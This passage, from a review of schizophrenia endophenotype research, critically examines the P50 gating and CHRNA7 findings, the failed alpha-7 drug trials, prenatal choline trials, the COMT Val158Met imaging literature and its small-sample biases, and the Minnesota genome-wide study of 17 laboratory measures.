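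A replication should have measured gating in new families, but few genetic studies recorded the P50. Other groups therefore looked for linkage to schizophrenia instead, which gave up the supposed advantage of the endophenotype. American families collected by the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) gave a linkage score of 1.5 at the same marker, and a study of Bantu families in southern Africa was also positive, but two other studies, one of them Canadian, found no linkage. A later analysis of the NIMH families, which used more markers and assumed a dominant gene, raised their score to about 3.9.

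### CHRNA7 and its partial duplicate

The marker from 1997 lies within 120,000 DNA letters of CHRNA7, the gene for the alpha-7 nicotinic receptor. This receptor is a channel in nerve cell membranes that opens when it binds nicotine or acetylcholine, one of the brain's chemical messengers. According to the Colorado group's theory, the first click releases acetylcholine, which opens alpha-7 receptors on inhibitory neurons in the hippocampus. Those neurons then dampen the response to the second click. If a person has too few working receptors, the second response should stay large.

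Pharmacology gives this theory some support. The review *Nicotinic Receptors* reports that smoking largely restores the P50 ratio in patients, and that drugs which block alpha-7 receptors weaken gating. According to *Current Concepts and Treatments of Schizophrenia*, studies have also linked weak gating to a lower density of these receptors in the brain. Nicotine acts on several kinds of receptor, though, so its effect alone does not show that alpha-7 is responsible. *Smoking Behaviour and Mental Health Disorders* also describes the improvement as transient. The same review reports that the odds of smoking are more than five times as high in people with schizophrenia as in the general population. Some researchers interpret this as self-medication, but it also means that a patient's ratio may depend on when they last smoked.

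None of this shows that inherited differences in CHRNA7 cause schizophrenia, because a receptor can be essential to gating without varying much between people. Researchers had to find a variant to establish a genetic cause. The Colorado group screened the parts of the gene that code for the protein and found none that distinguished a large share of patients from other people.

Freedman and colleagues then tried to narrow down the region with a transmission test. A parent passes on each of their two versions of a marker half the time. If parents pass one version to ill children more often than that, the marker probably lies close to a risk variant. In 62 sets of two parents and an ill child, one marker near the gene gave a p value of 0.007, or 0.03 when estimated by simulation. In 47 other families, the p value was 0.019. But the marker that had produced the score of 5.3 showed no significant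 association (p = 0.26). The researchers attributed this to the marker's lack of variety, since two versions account for 90% of the copies in the population.

The group next looked at the promoter, the stretch of DNA that controls how much of the receptor a cell makes, and reported variants there associated with schizophrenia and with weaker gating. Such variants would explain how the receptor could be scarce even if the protein is normal. However, the evidence came from candidate-gene comparisons, which have a poor record of replication.

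A second, incomplete copy of the gene, CHRFAM7A, complicates this work. It lies within about a million DNA letters of CHRNA7 and contains four unrelated segments followed by a duplicate of the last six of CHRNA7's ten segments. The duplicate is more than 99% identical to the original, so laboratories struggle to tell which copy a variant belongs to. *Genetic Determinants of Gating Functions*, a 2020 review, found that studies had fairly consistently associated CHRFAM7A with P50 gating. In cell experiments, the CHRFAM7A protein can join alpha-7 receptors and weaken their response, but whether such mixed receptors form in living neurons is an open question, according to *The Human-Restricted Isoform of the α7 nAChR, CHRFAM7A*. Only humans have CHRFAM7A, so a drug that works on alpha-7 receptors in mice may act differently in patients.

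### Genome-wide studies and the 15q13.3 deletion

Large GWAS have given little support to CHRNA7 as a major gene for schizophrenia. *Nicotinic Acetylcholine Receptor Dysfunction in Addiction* describes the 2022 study by Trubetskoy and colleagues, who compared 76,755 people with schizophrenia with 243,649 people without it and found 342 common risk variants. Most of these change the odds of illness by only a few per cent. A common CHRNA7 variant with an effect large enough to produce the family results should have stood out in a study of this size, but the gene is not among the leading signals. A cluster of other nicotinic receptor genes, tens of millions of base pairs further along chromosome 15, is associated with schizophrenia, and variants there also influence nicotine dependence.

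A GWAS could have missed some kinds of variant in CHRNA7. The near-identical duplicate makes this region difficult to measure, and the families in the 1997 study might each have carried a rare mutation near the gene. Nobody has identified such a mutation in the twenty-nine years since.

One rare mutation in the region, the 15q13.3 deletion, does raise the risk of schizophrenia. It removes one of a person's two copies of a stretch of DNA that includes CHRNA7. In 2008 Stefansson and colleagues found it in about 0.17% of patients (one in 600) and 0.02% of comparison subjects. This roughly tenfold increase in risk is far larger than the effect of any common variant, but very few patients carry the deletion.

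The deletion is also a poor guide to which gene matters, because it usually removes several neighbouring genes along with CHRNA7, and any of them could contribute to the risk. Its effects are broad. *The Human-Restricted Isoform of the α7 nAChR, CHRFAM7A* lists epilepsy, intellectual disability and autism among the conditions connected with deletions and duplications in this part of the chromosome. The deletion therefore makes a role for CHRNA7 plausible but doesn't establish it, and it provides little evidence about whether weak gating is related to the illness.

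### The drug trials

Drug developers did not need a proven risk variant to target the alpha-7 receptor. If the receptor supports gating, and poor gating contributes to poor concentration and memory, a drug that activates it might help patients whatever the cause of their illness. Antipsychotics do little for these problems, so an effective treatment would have been valuable.

The first compound was DMXB-A, also called GTS-21, a partial agonist that activates the receptor less strongly than acetylcholine does. The Colorado group gave it to 12 nonsmoking patients, and both their gating and their scores on a cognitive test improved. Developers then ran larger trials, in which patients took the new drug or a placebo alongside their usual antipsychotic.

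| Trial | Patients | Length | Main result | P50 reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMXB-A, first trial | 12 | Single days | Cognition improved | Yes, improved |
| DMXB-A, phase 2 | 31 | 4 weeks per dose | No gain in cognition | No |
| TC-5619, first phase 2 | 185 | 12 weeks | Cognition and negative symptoms improved | No |
| TC-5619, second phase 2 | 477 | 24 weeks | No benefit | No |
| ABT-126, lower doses | 207 | 12 weeks | Gain in cognition not significant | No |
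| ABT-126, higher doses | 157 | 12 weeks | No significant gain in cognition | No |
| Encenicline, phase 2b | 317 | 3 months | Lower dose improved cognition | No |
| Encenicline, two phase 3 trials | 1,515 | 6 months | No benefit on either main measure | No |

DMXB-A and TC-5619 each had a promising first trial but failed in a larger or longer one. *Phase 2 Trial of an Alpha-7 Nicotinic Receptor Agonist (TC-5619)* describes the larger test of TC-5619. Neither 5 nor 50 milligrams a day improved the main measure, negative symptoms such as loss of motivation and flat emotion (p = 0.16 and 0.69).

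Of the alpha-7 drugs, encenicline went furthest in development. BioCentury's *Encenicline* (2015) reports that in the phase 2b trial, a daily dose of 0.27 milligrams improved scores on a computerised cognitive battery (p = 0.034). The higher dose of 0.9 milligrams had a smaller, nonsignificant effect (p = 0.255). On a second battery, which only the American patients took, both doses beat the placebo by about two points, but neither difference was significant.

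FORUM Pharmaceuticals then ran two identical phase 3 trials with about 750 patients each. To succeed, the drug had to improve both scores on a standard set of cognitive tests and an interviewer's rating of how well patients managed everyday tasks. *The difficulties in going from P2 to P3 in CNS trials* (ISCTM, 2017), a presentation to a society for psychiatric clinical trials, reports that patients on the drug improved on both measures, but patients on placebo improved about as much. FORUM closed within months.

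Of the trials in the table, only the first and smallest reported the P50 as an outcome. The large trials tested the alpha-7 receptor as a drug target without checking whether the drugs improved P50 gating, the trait that had led researchers to the receptor.

### Why the drugs failed

The company first blamed an unusually strong placebo response. At European sites, patients on the placebo gained about 4.5 points on the cognitive tests, close to half a standard deviation among healthy people. Practice probably contributed, because patients took the same tests repeatedly. But a high placebo response does not by itself hide a drug's effect. If practice adds four points to everyone's score and the drug adds two more, the groups will still differ by two points, unless patients are near the top of the scale or the extra gains vary widely.

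Some patients did not take their tablets. According to ISCTM, 4–5% of those assigned to encenicline had no trace of the drug in their blood at any visit, and 17–18% had none in at least one sample. Even if that 17–18% had never taken the drug, the average effect would have shrunk by less than a fifth.

Analysts later excluded patients with no drug in their blood, patients on two antipsychotics and patients whose scores had changed sharply before treatment began. In the remaining data the drug did somewhat better than the placebo, though the presenters questioned whether the difference would matter to patients. The analysts chose these exclusions after seeing the results. Because the placebo contained no drug, the blood test could detect skipped tablets only in the treatment groups, so the exclusions removed patients who skipped their tablets from those groups but not from the placebo group.

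A more serious problem is that FORUM dropped the only dose with a significant result in phase 2b. The phase 3 trials used 1.0 and 2.0 milligrams of encenicline hydrochloride. One milligram of this salt contains about 0.9 milligrams of encenicline, so the lower dose matched the one that had missed its main target in phase 2b, and the higher was twice as large. The significant result was weak, with a p value of 0.034 for one of two doses, and may have been a fluke, but if it was real, the phase 3 trials tested the wrong doses.

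Alpha-7 receptors desensitise, meaning they stop responding if a drug stays attached to them, so a higher dose could plausibly have less effect. Desensitisation could also explain why nicotine improves gating only briefly, and why DMXB-A helped patients on single days but not over four weeks. Freedman's group has favoured an explanation of this kind. AVL-3288 offered a partial test, because it strengthens the receptor's natural response to acetylcholine rather than opening the receptor itself, which should make desensitisation less of a problem. *Physiologic Functions and Therapeutic Applications of α7 Nicotinic Acetylcholine Receptor* reports that in a small early trial the compound changed neither P50 gating nor cognition at either of two doses.

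It is also possible that the receptor was the wrong target, or that weak gating accompanies schizophrenia without contributing to its symptoms. Recording the P50 in the large trials would have helped to distinguish these possibilities. If gating had improved but cognition had not, that would have suggested that weak gating does not contribute to cognitive problems, at least in adults. If neither had improved, the drug or the dose would more likely have been the problem. Because the trials did not report the P50, their failure is strong evidence against these drugs as treatments but much weaker evidence against the theory of gating. The genetic evidence is a better reason to doubt CHRNA7.

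### Choline before birth

Freedman and his colleagues also proposed that adulthood is too late to intervene. Alpha-7 receptors are plentiful in the fetal brain, where they seem to help inhibitory circuits mature. A drug given 20 years later might not undo a fault in those circuits. For prenatal treatment, the group chose choline, a nutrient in eggs and meat that activates alpha-7 receptors at the concentrations found in amniotic fluid, and they had begun this work well before encenicline failed. *Prenatal Primary Prevention of Mental Illness by Micronutrient Supplements in Pregnancy* argues more broadly for nutrients during pregnancy as a first step in prevention.

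Their first trial enrolled 100 healthy pregnant women. According to Psychiatric News (2015), the treatment group took 6,300 milligrams a day of phosphatidylcholine, a fat that contains choline, and researchers recorded the P50 in 86 of the babies. At about five weeks, babies in the choline group were more likely to have normal gating. At 13 weeks the groups did not differ, although the babies themselves had received supplements for most of that time. Choline may have sped up a development that the other babies completed soon afterwards.

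Parents rated 49 of the children at 40 months. Children in the choline group had fewer attention problems and were less withdrawn, but the groups did not differ on eight other scores from the same questionnaire, including aggression, anxiety and the total. *Choline During Pregnancy and Child Neurodevelopment* (Gould, Hines and colleagues, 2025) reviewed this trial and three others, with 338 participants in all, and concluded that the evidence was too weak to support or refute a benefit. One of the other three trials, with 140 women, had found no effect on any outcome.

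The Colorado researchers published a larger trial in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Prenatal Choline Trial Finds 7.78-Point IQ Difference at Age 4* (2026) reports that 206 women took either 9,000 milligrams of phosphatidylcholine a day or a placebo from week 16 of pregnancy until delivery. Parents rated 142 of the children between the ages of 18 months and four years. Social withdrawal was elevated in 4% of the choline group and 24% of the placebo group, or roughly 3 children against 17. Attention problems, the other main outcome, did not improve significantly.

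The difference in withdrawal is too large to attribute to chance alone, and it agrees with the earlier trial. But about a third of the women had dropped out by the four-year follow-up, and those who stayed may not have been typical. The trial's registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah (2017), lists one main outcome, behaviour at age four as measured by the full questionnaire. The published analysis had two, both individual scales from that questionnaire.

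News coverage focused on IQ, a secondary outcome, which was 7.78 points higher in the choline group at age four. Only 103 children took the test, half the number of women enrolled. Assuming the usual spread of IQ scores, the true difference could be from about 2 to 14 points. KYMA's *Study on prenatal supplement linked to higher IQ scores in children* (2026), a CBS News report, describes health experts as sceptical of the IQ finding.

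Even if choline has a real benefit, it may not work through gating. The body also uses choline to build cell membranes and to supply chemical groups for other reactions, so the supplement could affect the brain without acting on alpha-7 receptors. The registry entry does not list the P50 among the outcomes. The trial also cannot show whether choline prevents schizophrenia. Its oldest children are about nine, and with a lifetime risk near 1%, only one or two of the 142 would be expected to develop the illness even without treatment.

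## COMT Val158Met and candidate-gene brain imaging

The Colorado group started with a laboratory trait and searched for the gene behind it, whereas COMT researchers started with a gene that had a common variant of known chemical effect and looked for its influence on cognitive tests and brain scans. Farrell, Werge and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating historical candidate genes for schizophrenia*, counted 81 papers on COMT and schizophrenia up to 2008, more than for any of the 24 other genes they reviewed.

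### Why COMT looked ideal

The COMT gene codes for catechol-O-methyltransferase, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine. Drugs that block dopamine receptors relieve psychosis, and dopamine also influences how well the prefrontal cortex holds information in mind. In many other brain regions, nerve cells clear dopamine by pumping it back in through a transporter. The prefrontal cortex has few of these transporters and relies more on the enzyme. According to *A Functional Polymorphism in the COMT Gene and Performance on a Test*, the enzyme accounts for more than 60% of dopamine breakdown in the frontal cortex but at most 15% in the striatum, deeper in the brain.

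A change in one DNA letter replaces the amino acid valine (Val) with methionine (Met) at position 158 of the COMT enzyme. The enzyme also has a shorter form in which the same position is number 108, so many papers write "Val108/158Met". The Met version is less stable when warm and has a quarter of the Val version's activity. In people of European ancestry, about half of all copies of the gene are Met, so roughly a quarter of people have two Met copies and a quarter have two Val copies.

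Researchers knew more about COMT than about most candidate genes, because biochemists had measured how the Val158Met variant changes the gene's product. Tunbridge, Narajos and colleagues point out in *Which Dopamine Polymorphisms Are Functional?* that researchers often assume a variant acts by changing its gene's product, although the evidence is not always clear.

The gene's location also suggested a link to schizophrenia. *Genetic and Neurochemical Modulation of Prefrontal Cognitive Functions in Children* places it at 22q11, a region of chromosome 22. Some people are missing part of this region on one of their two copies of the chromosome, a deletion that greatly increases the risk of schizophrenia. Like the 15q13.3 deletion, however, it removes many genes at once.

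The deletion also fits poorly with the theory that the Val version of COMT raises risk by removing prefrontal dopamine too fast. People with the deletion have only one copy of COMT, so they should make less of the enzyme and keep more dopamine, as people with the Met version do. If the theory is right, losing a copy should be protective. Researchers could reconcile the two by proposing that the prefrontal cortex works best at a middle level of dopamine, a relationship known as an inverted U. This is biologically plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because either version of the gene can then count as the harmful one.

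### The 2001 study

Egan, Goldberg and colleagues (2001), in *Effect of COMT Val108/158 Met genotype on frontal lobe function*, tested 175 patients with schizophrenia, 219 of their unaffected siblings and 55 healthy people on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. In this test, people sort cards by colour, shape or number and must work out the rule from feedback. The rule then changes without warning. Someone who keeps following the old rule makes perseverative errors, which are common after damage to the frontal lobes. Participants with more copies of the Met allele made fewer of these errors, and genotype explained 4% of the variance in how often they occurred (p = 0.001).

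The researchers also scanned three subgroups of 11 to 16 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses changes in blood oxygen as a sign of nerve cell activity. During the scan, participants did the n-back task, a working memory test in which they view a series of items and recall the one shown a set number of steps earlier. Those with more Met copies needed less prefrontal activity to perform at a given level, which the researchers interpreted as greater efficiency. At the frequencies given above, a group of 12 people contains about three with two Met copies and three with two Val copies.

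Finally, Egan and colleagues ran a transmission test, like the one the Colorado group used for CHRNA7, on 104 sets of two parents and an ill child. The parents had passed the Val version to their ill children more often than chance would predict. The researchers concluded that Val impairs prefrontal function and thereby slightly increases the risk of schizophrenia.

An effect of 4% is large for a common variant. By the power formula given earlier, a GWAS of card sorting would need only about 1,000 people to detect it.

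### Why scans were expected to show larger effects

Imaging geneticists, who usually called their measures "intermediate phenotypes", expected COMT to affect brain activity more strongly than test scores, and test scores more strongly than diagnosis. A gene acts on cells, whereas a person's performance also depends on many other things, including education, motivation and choice of strategy. *Abnormal fMRI Response of the Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex in Cognitively Intact Siblings* gave some support to this idea. Patients' siblings with normal cognitive performance had an abnormal prefrontal response during the n-back task, so the scan apparently detected a familial difference that the tests did not.

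Suppose that a genotype correlates at 0.3 with brain activation, that activation correlates at 0.3 with a test score, and that the gene affects the score only through that activation. The genotype then correlates with the score at 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. It explains 9% of the variance in activation but only 0.8% of the variance in the score, so a scanning study would need about a tenth as many people to detect the gene's effect as a study of test scores would.

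Takizawa, Tochigi and colleagues (2009) wrote in *Association between Catechol-O-Methyltrasferase Val108/158Met Genotype and Prefrontal Hemodynamic Response in Schizophrenia* that imaging studies had shown brain function to be a sensitive intermediate phenotype, but acknowledged that the link between COMT and schizophrenia itself was still unclear.

### Two meta-analyses

A meta-analysis of the imaging studies, *Neural substrates of pleiotropic action of genetic variation in COMT* (2010), seemed to confirm the prediction. It found a large effect of genotype on prefrontal activation (*d* = 0.73) and no evidence of publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones. The effect favoured Met in cognitive tasks and Val in emotional ones. The paper concluded that these results validated using intermediate phenotypes to connect genes with behaviour.

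Two years earlier, Barnett, Scoriels and Munafo (2008) had reached a very different result in *Meta-analysis of the cognitive effects of the catechol O-methyl transferase gene*. They pooled results for six cognitive measures, including the card-sorting test that Egan and colleagues had used, and found no association for most of them. The exception was IQ, with a tiny effect (*d* = 0.06, or about one IQ point). The n-back results were not robust, and the effect ran in opposite directions in patients (*d* = 0.40) and other people (*d* = −0.27). Barnett and colleagues also found evidence of publication bias, and the reported effects had become smaller over time.

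The two meta-analyses could both be correct. Between two groups of equal size, a *d* of 0.73 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34, and a *d* of 0.06 to one of 0.03. By the multiplication rule above, these results would be compatible if prefrontal activation correlated with IQ at only about 0.09. But researchers measured activation to learn about cognition, and with a correlation that weak they would learn very little. The imaging effect would also have to be real. A *d* of 0.73 implies that genotype explains about 12% of the variance in activation, and a GWAS of some 300 people could detect an effect that large.

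### How small studies exaggerate effects

A literature of small studies can show a large average effect even when the true effect is very small. Suppose that the true difference in activation between two genotype groups is *d* = 0.15, or 0.6% of the variance, and that many laboratories each scan 25 people per group. In a typical study, chance moves the observed difference up or down by about 0.28. To reach p < 0.05, a laboratory must observe a difference of at least 0.57, nearly four times the true value. About 7% of the laboratories will do so in the right direction, and a few others will do so in the wrong direction.

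If journals publish only the significant results in the right direction, the average published effect will be about 0.7. This happens without anyone making a mistake or cheating, because the laboratories that got significant results were the ones in which chance exaggerated the effect. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it is weaker in larger studies.

| People in each study | Chance of a significant result in the right direction | Average effect in those studies (true value 0.15) |
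|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7% | 0.69 |
| 500 | 39% | 0.24 |
| 2,000 | 92% | 0.16 |

The table also shows why reported effects tend to shrink over the years. Later studies usually have more participants, and journals are more willing to publish negative results once there is a well-known claim to refute.

A sample of 50 was not small for this field. *The Effects of The COMT val108/158met Polymorphism on BOLD Activation* describes its 50 healthy volunteers as a large cohort. Of these, 13 had two Met copies and 14 had two Val copies.

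Flexible analysis makes the problem worse. A researcher can count Met copies, compare the two extreme groups, or compare everyone who has a Met copy with everyone who doesn't. The researcher can also analyse men and women together or separately, and choose from many tasks and brain regions. If COMT had no effect, ten independent analyses would have a 40% chance of producing at least one p value below 0.05. Real analyses overlap, which lowers the chance, but a brain scan allows far more than ten. The interpretation is flexible too. Egan and colleagues took lower activity in people with the Met version as a sign of efficiency. Several later studies found higher activity in people with the Met version, which one could just as easily take as a sign of stronger engagement.

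The imaging meta-analysis found no sign of publication bias, but this is weak evidence that the effect was real. The usual tests compare small and large studies, because a small study needs a bigger effect to be significant. If nearly all the studies are small, there is little difference to detect. The tests may also miss bias within a study, when researchers run several analyses and report the one that worked. A later meta-analysis, *Lack of Meta-Analytic Evidence for an Impact of COMT Val158Met Genotype* (Nickl-Jockschat, Janouschek and colleagues, 2015), reported no good evidence that the variant changes brain activity when people use working memory.

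### COMT and other candidate genes in large samples

The best way to settle the question was to test many more people. In *Most Reported Genetic Associations With General Intelligence Are Probably False Positives*, Chabris, Hebert and colleagues (2011) retested 12 variants that earlier studies had linked to general intelligence, including one in COMT, in three samples of 5,571, 1,759 and 2,441 people. Only 1 of their 32 tests reached p < 0.05, about what chance alone would produce (between one and two). The largest sample would almost certainly have detected a variant explaining even 0.5% of the variance, an eighth of the effect that Egan and colleagues reported for card sorting.

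In *Gender-Specific Effects of the Catechol-O-Methyltransferase Val108/158Met Polymorphism*, Barnett, Heron and colleagues did find an effect of COMT on cognition in a study of 8,707 British children. Boys with the Met version did better on verbal IQ and working memory, but girls did not. The large sample gives this result some weight, but effects that appear in only one sex often fail to replicate, and in the 2008 meta-analysis the effect on IQ did not differ significantly between the sexes.

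The COMT variant has little or no association with schizophrenia itself. Farrell and colleagues looked up 25 historical candidate genes in a GWAS of about 34,000 patients and 46,000 comparison subjects. The COMT variant had an odds ratio of 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.01, p = 0.56), where 1 means no effect. Across that interval, each copy changes the odds of schizophrenia by at most 3%. Pooled results from older candidate-gene studies had already given an odds ratio of 1.00.

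The GWAS found no support for 21 of the 25 genes. Two of the other four, NOTCH4 and TNF, lie in a region full of immune genes where thousands of variants are associated with schizophrenia, so the signal may come from other genes. The remaining two, DRD2 and GRM3, code for a dopamine receptor and a glutamate receptor, and the candidate-gene studies had missed both. In *No Evidence That Schizophrenia Candidate Genes Are More Associated With Schizophrenia*, Johnson, Border and colleagues (2017) considered all the variants in the most-studied genes, in case earlier researchers had picked the right genes but the wrong variants. As a group, these genes were no more associated with schizophrenia than comparison genes.

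Low power explains much of this record. Farrell and colleagues calculated that a study of 1,000 patients and 1,000 healthy people has a 0.03% chance of detecting, at the genome-wide threshold, a common variant that raises risk by 15%, which is already a large effect for schizophrenia. They also noted that COMT and CHRNA7 were first reported with unimpressive results for schizophrenia but somewhat stronger ones for an endophenotype. Researchers at the time took this pattern as a sign that endophenotypes were more sensitive, but it would also appear if they had several traits to choose from and emphasised the one with the lowest p value. Jonathan Flint and Marcus Munafò had already argued in a 2007 review that genetic effects on endophenotypes looked no larger than effects on the disorders.

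### Brain scans and behaviour

The argument for imaging also required a reasonably strong link between brain measures and behaviour. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, measured such links in three datasets with about 50,000 people in total. In a sample of 3,928 American children, the median absolute correlation between a brain feature and a measure of cognition or mental health was 0.01. Only the top 1% of correlations exceeded 0.06, and the largest that replicated was 0.16. In a smaller adult sample, correlations with brain activity during tasks had a similar distribution to those with resting connectivity.

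A typical imaging study has about 25 participants. Marek and colleagues found that at that size, 99% of estimates fell within 0.52 of the true correlation, a range wide enough that two laboratories could easily reach opposite conclusions. Even with 1,000 participants, half of the significant correlations were at least twice their true size. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.06 required 9,500 participants after correcting for the number of tests.

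Marek and colleagues' results, though not about genes, undermine the earlier example of a 0.3 correlation between activation and a test score. The correlation of 0.09 that would reconcile the two COMT meta-analyses is more realistic but still higher than nearly all those they found. Their conclusion applies mainly to studies that test one brain feature at a time, as most COMT studies did. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) replied in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* that models combining signals from many regions can replicate with fewer people.

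### Imaging as a way to explain mechanism

Imaging geneticists can argue that their work is useful even if it does not find genes. Once a GWAS has linked a variant to schizophrenia, scans might help trace the steps from gene to illness, which is the second benefit Gottesman and Gould expected.

COMT supports this defence only in part. The first step, from the variant to the enzyme, is solid, and the next, from dopamine to prefrontal function, has some experimental support. In small studies, drugs that raise dopamine levels improved performance in people with two Val copies and worsened it in people with two Met copies, as the inverted U predicts. Marek and colleagues exempt such experiments from their warning because drugs tend to have much larger effects than natural differences between people. But the claim that the drugs work differently in the two genotypes still rests on comparing small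 groups.

Large studies have found no increase in schizophrenia risk from the COMT variant, so there is no added risk for the brain scans to explain. Some researchers argue that biological evidence can make up for weak genetic evidence. Farrell and colleagues reject this as circular, because the weak genetic result is used to justify the same biology that is meant to support it. They also estimate that between a third and two-thirds of all human genes could interest a neuroscientist, so a chance finding will often be near a gene with a plausible biological link to the disorder.

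Alternatively, COMT may matter only in combination with other genes. Farrell and colleagues asked a leading COMT researcher to rate the evidence that the gene affects the risk of schizophrenia, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The researcher gave a 1 for an effect of COMT alone but a 4 for an effect that depends on other genes. Nobody can rule this out, but detecting interactions takes even larger samples than detecting simple effects.

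DRD2 would be a fairer test of the defence, since it has strong genetic support and codes for the receptor that antipsychotics block, but the samples would still have to be large. In GWAS of brain structure, even the strongest common variants typically explain less than 1% of the variance in a region's volume. If a DRD2 variant explained 0.5% of the variance in some measure of brain activity, a study testing only that variant and that measure would need about 1,600 people for 80% power.

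## Seventeen laboratory measures tested across the genome in Minnesota

COMT is a single gene, so studying it cannot show how endophenotypes in general compare with disorders. The psychiatric geneticists Jonathan Flint and Marcus Munafò made that comparison in 2007 by pooling published studies. In 2014, a group at the University of Minnesota tested 17 laboratory measures across the whole genome in about 4,900 people, the largest study of its kind at the time.

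### Pooled estimates of effect size

The endophenotype strategy works only if single variants affect the trait more strongly than they affect the disorder. Flint and Munafò (2007), in *The endophenotype concept in psychiatric genetics*, tested this assumption by meta-analysing genetic association studies of endophenotypes, and found effects no larger than those reported for other phenotypes. Endophenotype studies are usually small, which exaggerates published effects, so the true effects may compare even less favourably.

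Flint and Munafò also reviewed research on model organisms, in which experimenters control breeding and surroundings and can measure traits close to the underlying biology. Again they found no sign that genetic effects on such traits were larger. In an earlier mouse study, Turri and colleagues doubled the number of animals from 800 to 1,600 and could then link more than twice as many chromosome regions to fear-related behaviour, as one would expect if most of the effects are small. Flint and Munafò accepted that endophenotypes might be more reliable measures than diagnoses, but warned against assuming that their genetics would be simpler.

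Goldman and Ducci (2007), in *Deconstruction of Vulnerability to Complex Diseases*, reached the opposite conclusion the same year. They found that variants of known function had larger effects on intermediate phenotypes than variants from the first GWAS had on disease. The comparison may have been unfair. The disease estimates came from very large samples, where the winner's curse is weak. If the other estimates came from the small studies typical of the time, they would have looked larger even if the true effects were the same.

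The same problem affects a later meta-analysis, *Brain vs behavior* (Rose and Donohoe, 2013), which collected imaging and cognitive studies, published between 2005 and 2011, of nine schizophrenia risk genes. Imaging studies mostly reported medium or large effects, while cognitive studies commonly reported small ones. Rose and Donohoe took this as support for the idea that risk variants affect the brain more strongly than behaviour, but noted that larger studies reported smaller effects and that sample size might explain part of the difference.

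Differences in sample size could explain most of the gap between imaging and cognitive effect sizes, because Rose and Donohoe calculated effect sizes only for significant findings. As in the COMT example, a difference must be at least about 0.57 standard deviations to be significant in a scanning study with 25 people per group, but only about 0.18 in a cognitive study with 250 per group. Imaging effects would therefore look larger even if the gene had the same small effect on both measures.

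The effects also did not differ among the nine genes. Five (DAOA, DISC1, DTNBP1, NRG1 and RGS4) were candidate genes from before GWAS, and later GWAS did not support them. GWAS identified the other four. If genes with and without a real link to schizophrenia produce equally large effects in brain scans, the size of those effects probably reflects how researchers ran and published the studies.

### The Minnesota measures

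Meta-analysis could not avoid these problems, because it depends on what researchers choose to publish. The Minnesota group, led by the psychologist William Iacono, instead collected new genetic data on twins and their parents who had already visited its laboratory. Iacono (2018), in *Endophenotypes in psychiatric disease*, describes the participants as an unscreened sample, broadly representative of the state's population. The 17 measures came from five laboratory procedures.

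| Procedure | Measures | People with data |
|---|---|---|
| Resting EEG | Total power, power in four frequency bands, and the power and frequency of alpha waves at the back of the head | 3,948–3,966 |
| P300 | Height of the wave, and a factor representing its genetic part | 3,088–4,166 |
| Antisaccade | Error rate | 4,469 |
| Startle | Overall blink, and its change during unpleasant and pleasant pictures | 3,321–3,323 |
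| Skin conductance | Level, frequency and size of responses, and a general factor | 3,791–4,424 |

The P300 is a positive brain wave that appears about 300 milliseconds after an unexpected event. In Minnesota, participants watched images and responded to an occasional target while electrodes on the scalp recorded the wave. The P300 tends to be smaller in people with schizophrenia and in people who use alcohol, nicotine or cannabis heavily. Iacono considers it one of the most studied and best validated endophenotypes, with links to more than half a dozen disorders.

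For the resting EEG, participants relaxed with their eyes closed for five minutes while researchers measured how strongly the brain's electrical activity oscillated at different speeds. In the startle procedure, a sudden noise makes a person blink, and the blink is usually stronger when they are looking at an unpleasant picture and weaker when the picture is pleasant. Skin conductance rises with sweating and so indicates arousal. The antisaccade task, described earlier, requires participants to look away from a target.

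### One plan for every measure

The researchers decided on their analyses in advance, ran the same ones on all 17 measures and published everything together in a special issue of the journal *Psychophysiology* in December 2014. Iacono says they did this to avoid the practices that make findings fail to replicate.

If a gene affects none of 17 independent measures, testing it against all of them still has a 58% chance of producing at least one p value below 0.05. A laboratory could then publish a paper about that gene and, say, the startle blink, and leave out the other 16 tests. The Minnesota papers report all 17.

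Using the same analyses for each measure removed the flexibility in analysis that had weakened the COMT literature. Because the sample was unscreened, the researchers also could not adjust the entry criteria. Studies of antisaccade errors in patients' relatives had shown that such adjustments can create or remove a difference.

All of this lets a reader accept both the positive and the negative results as reported, but it does not make a small effect easier to detect.

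### Heritability without detectable variants

The measures were heritable, since identical twins resembled each other much more closely than fraternal twins did. The researchers also compared unrelated people to estimate SNP heritability, the share of the variance that the measured common variants explain together. Any two unrelated people share slightly more or less of their common variants than average. If pairs who share more also have more similar scores, this suggests that the variants influence the trait. A sample of 3,000 unrelated people contains about 4.5 million pairs, enough to reveal a pattern too weak to see in any single pair.

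Common variants together explained an appreciable part of the variance in each measure. For the P300, they explained roughly 40–50% of the heritable variance. The next step was to find the variants responsible. The group published five papers on common variants, one on rare coding variants and one on whole genomes.

| Search | Tested for each measure | Significant results across the 17 measures |
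|---|---|---|
| Common variants, one at a time | About 528,000 variants | 1 (antisaccade errors) |
| Common variants, grouped by gene | All genes covered | 7 genes, for 4 measures |
| Candidate genes | 204 genes | None |
| Rare coding variants, one at a time | 39,000–47,000 variants | 1 (theta waves) |
| Rare coding variants, grouped by gene | All genes covered | 1 (startle, pleasant pictures) |
| Sequenced genomes, one variant at a time | 13–15 million variants | None |
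| Sequenced variants extended to the full sample | 19–22 million variants | None, after correction of an error |
| Sequenced coding variants in the full sample, grouped by gene | About 16,000 genes | 4 genes, for 4 measures |

The one significant common variant, on chromosome 2, was associated with antisaccade errors. This effect, the strongest in the project, explained less than 1% of the variance, and Iacono says even that figure was undoubtedly inflated. The most promising variant for the P300 would reach genome-wide significance only in a sample of more than 20,000 people. It explains about 0.2% of the variance by the formula given earlier.

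If common variants together explain a quarter of the variance in the P300 and none explains more than 0.2%, at least 125 variants must be involved. The real number is probably much higher, because 0.2% is the estimate for the strongest variant and most of the others will be weaker.

Tests of whole genes did better than tests of single variants. The seven genes included GABRA1, which was associated with slow delta waves. It codes for part of a receptor that reduces nerve cell activity, so a role in brain rhythms is plausible. Two other genes associated with delta waves had no plausible connection with brain activity. All seven results needed replication in another sample.

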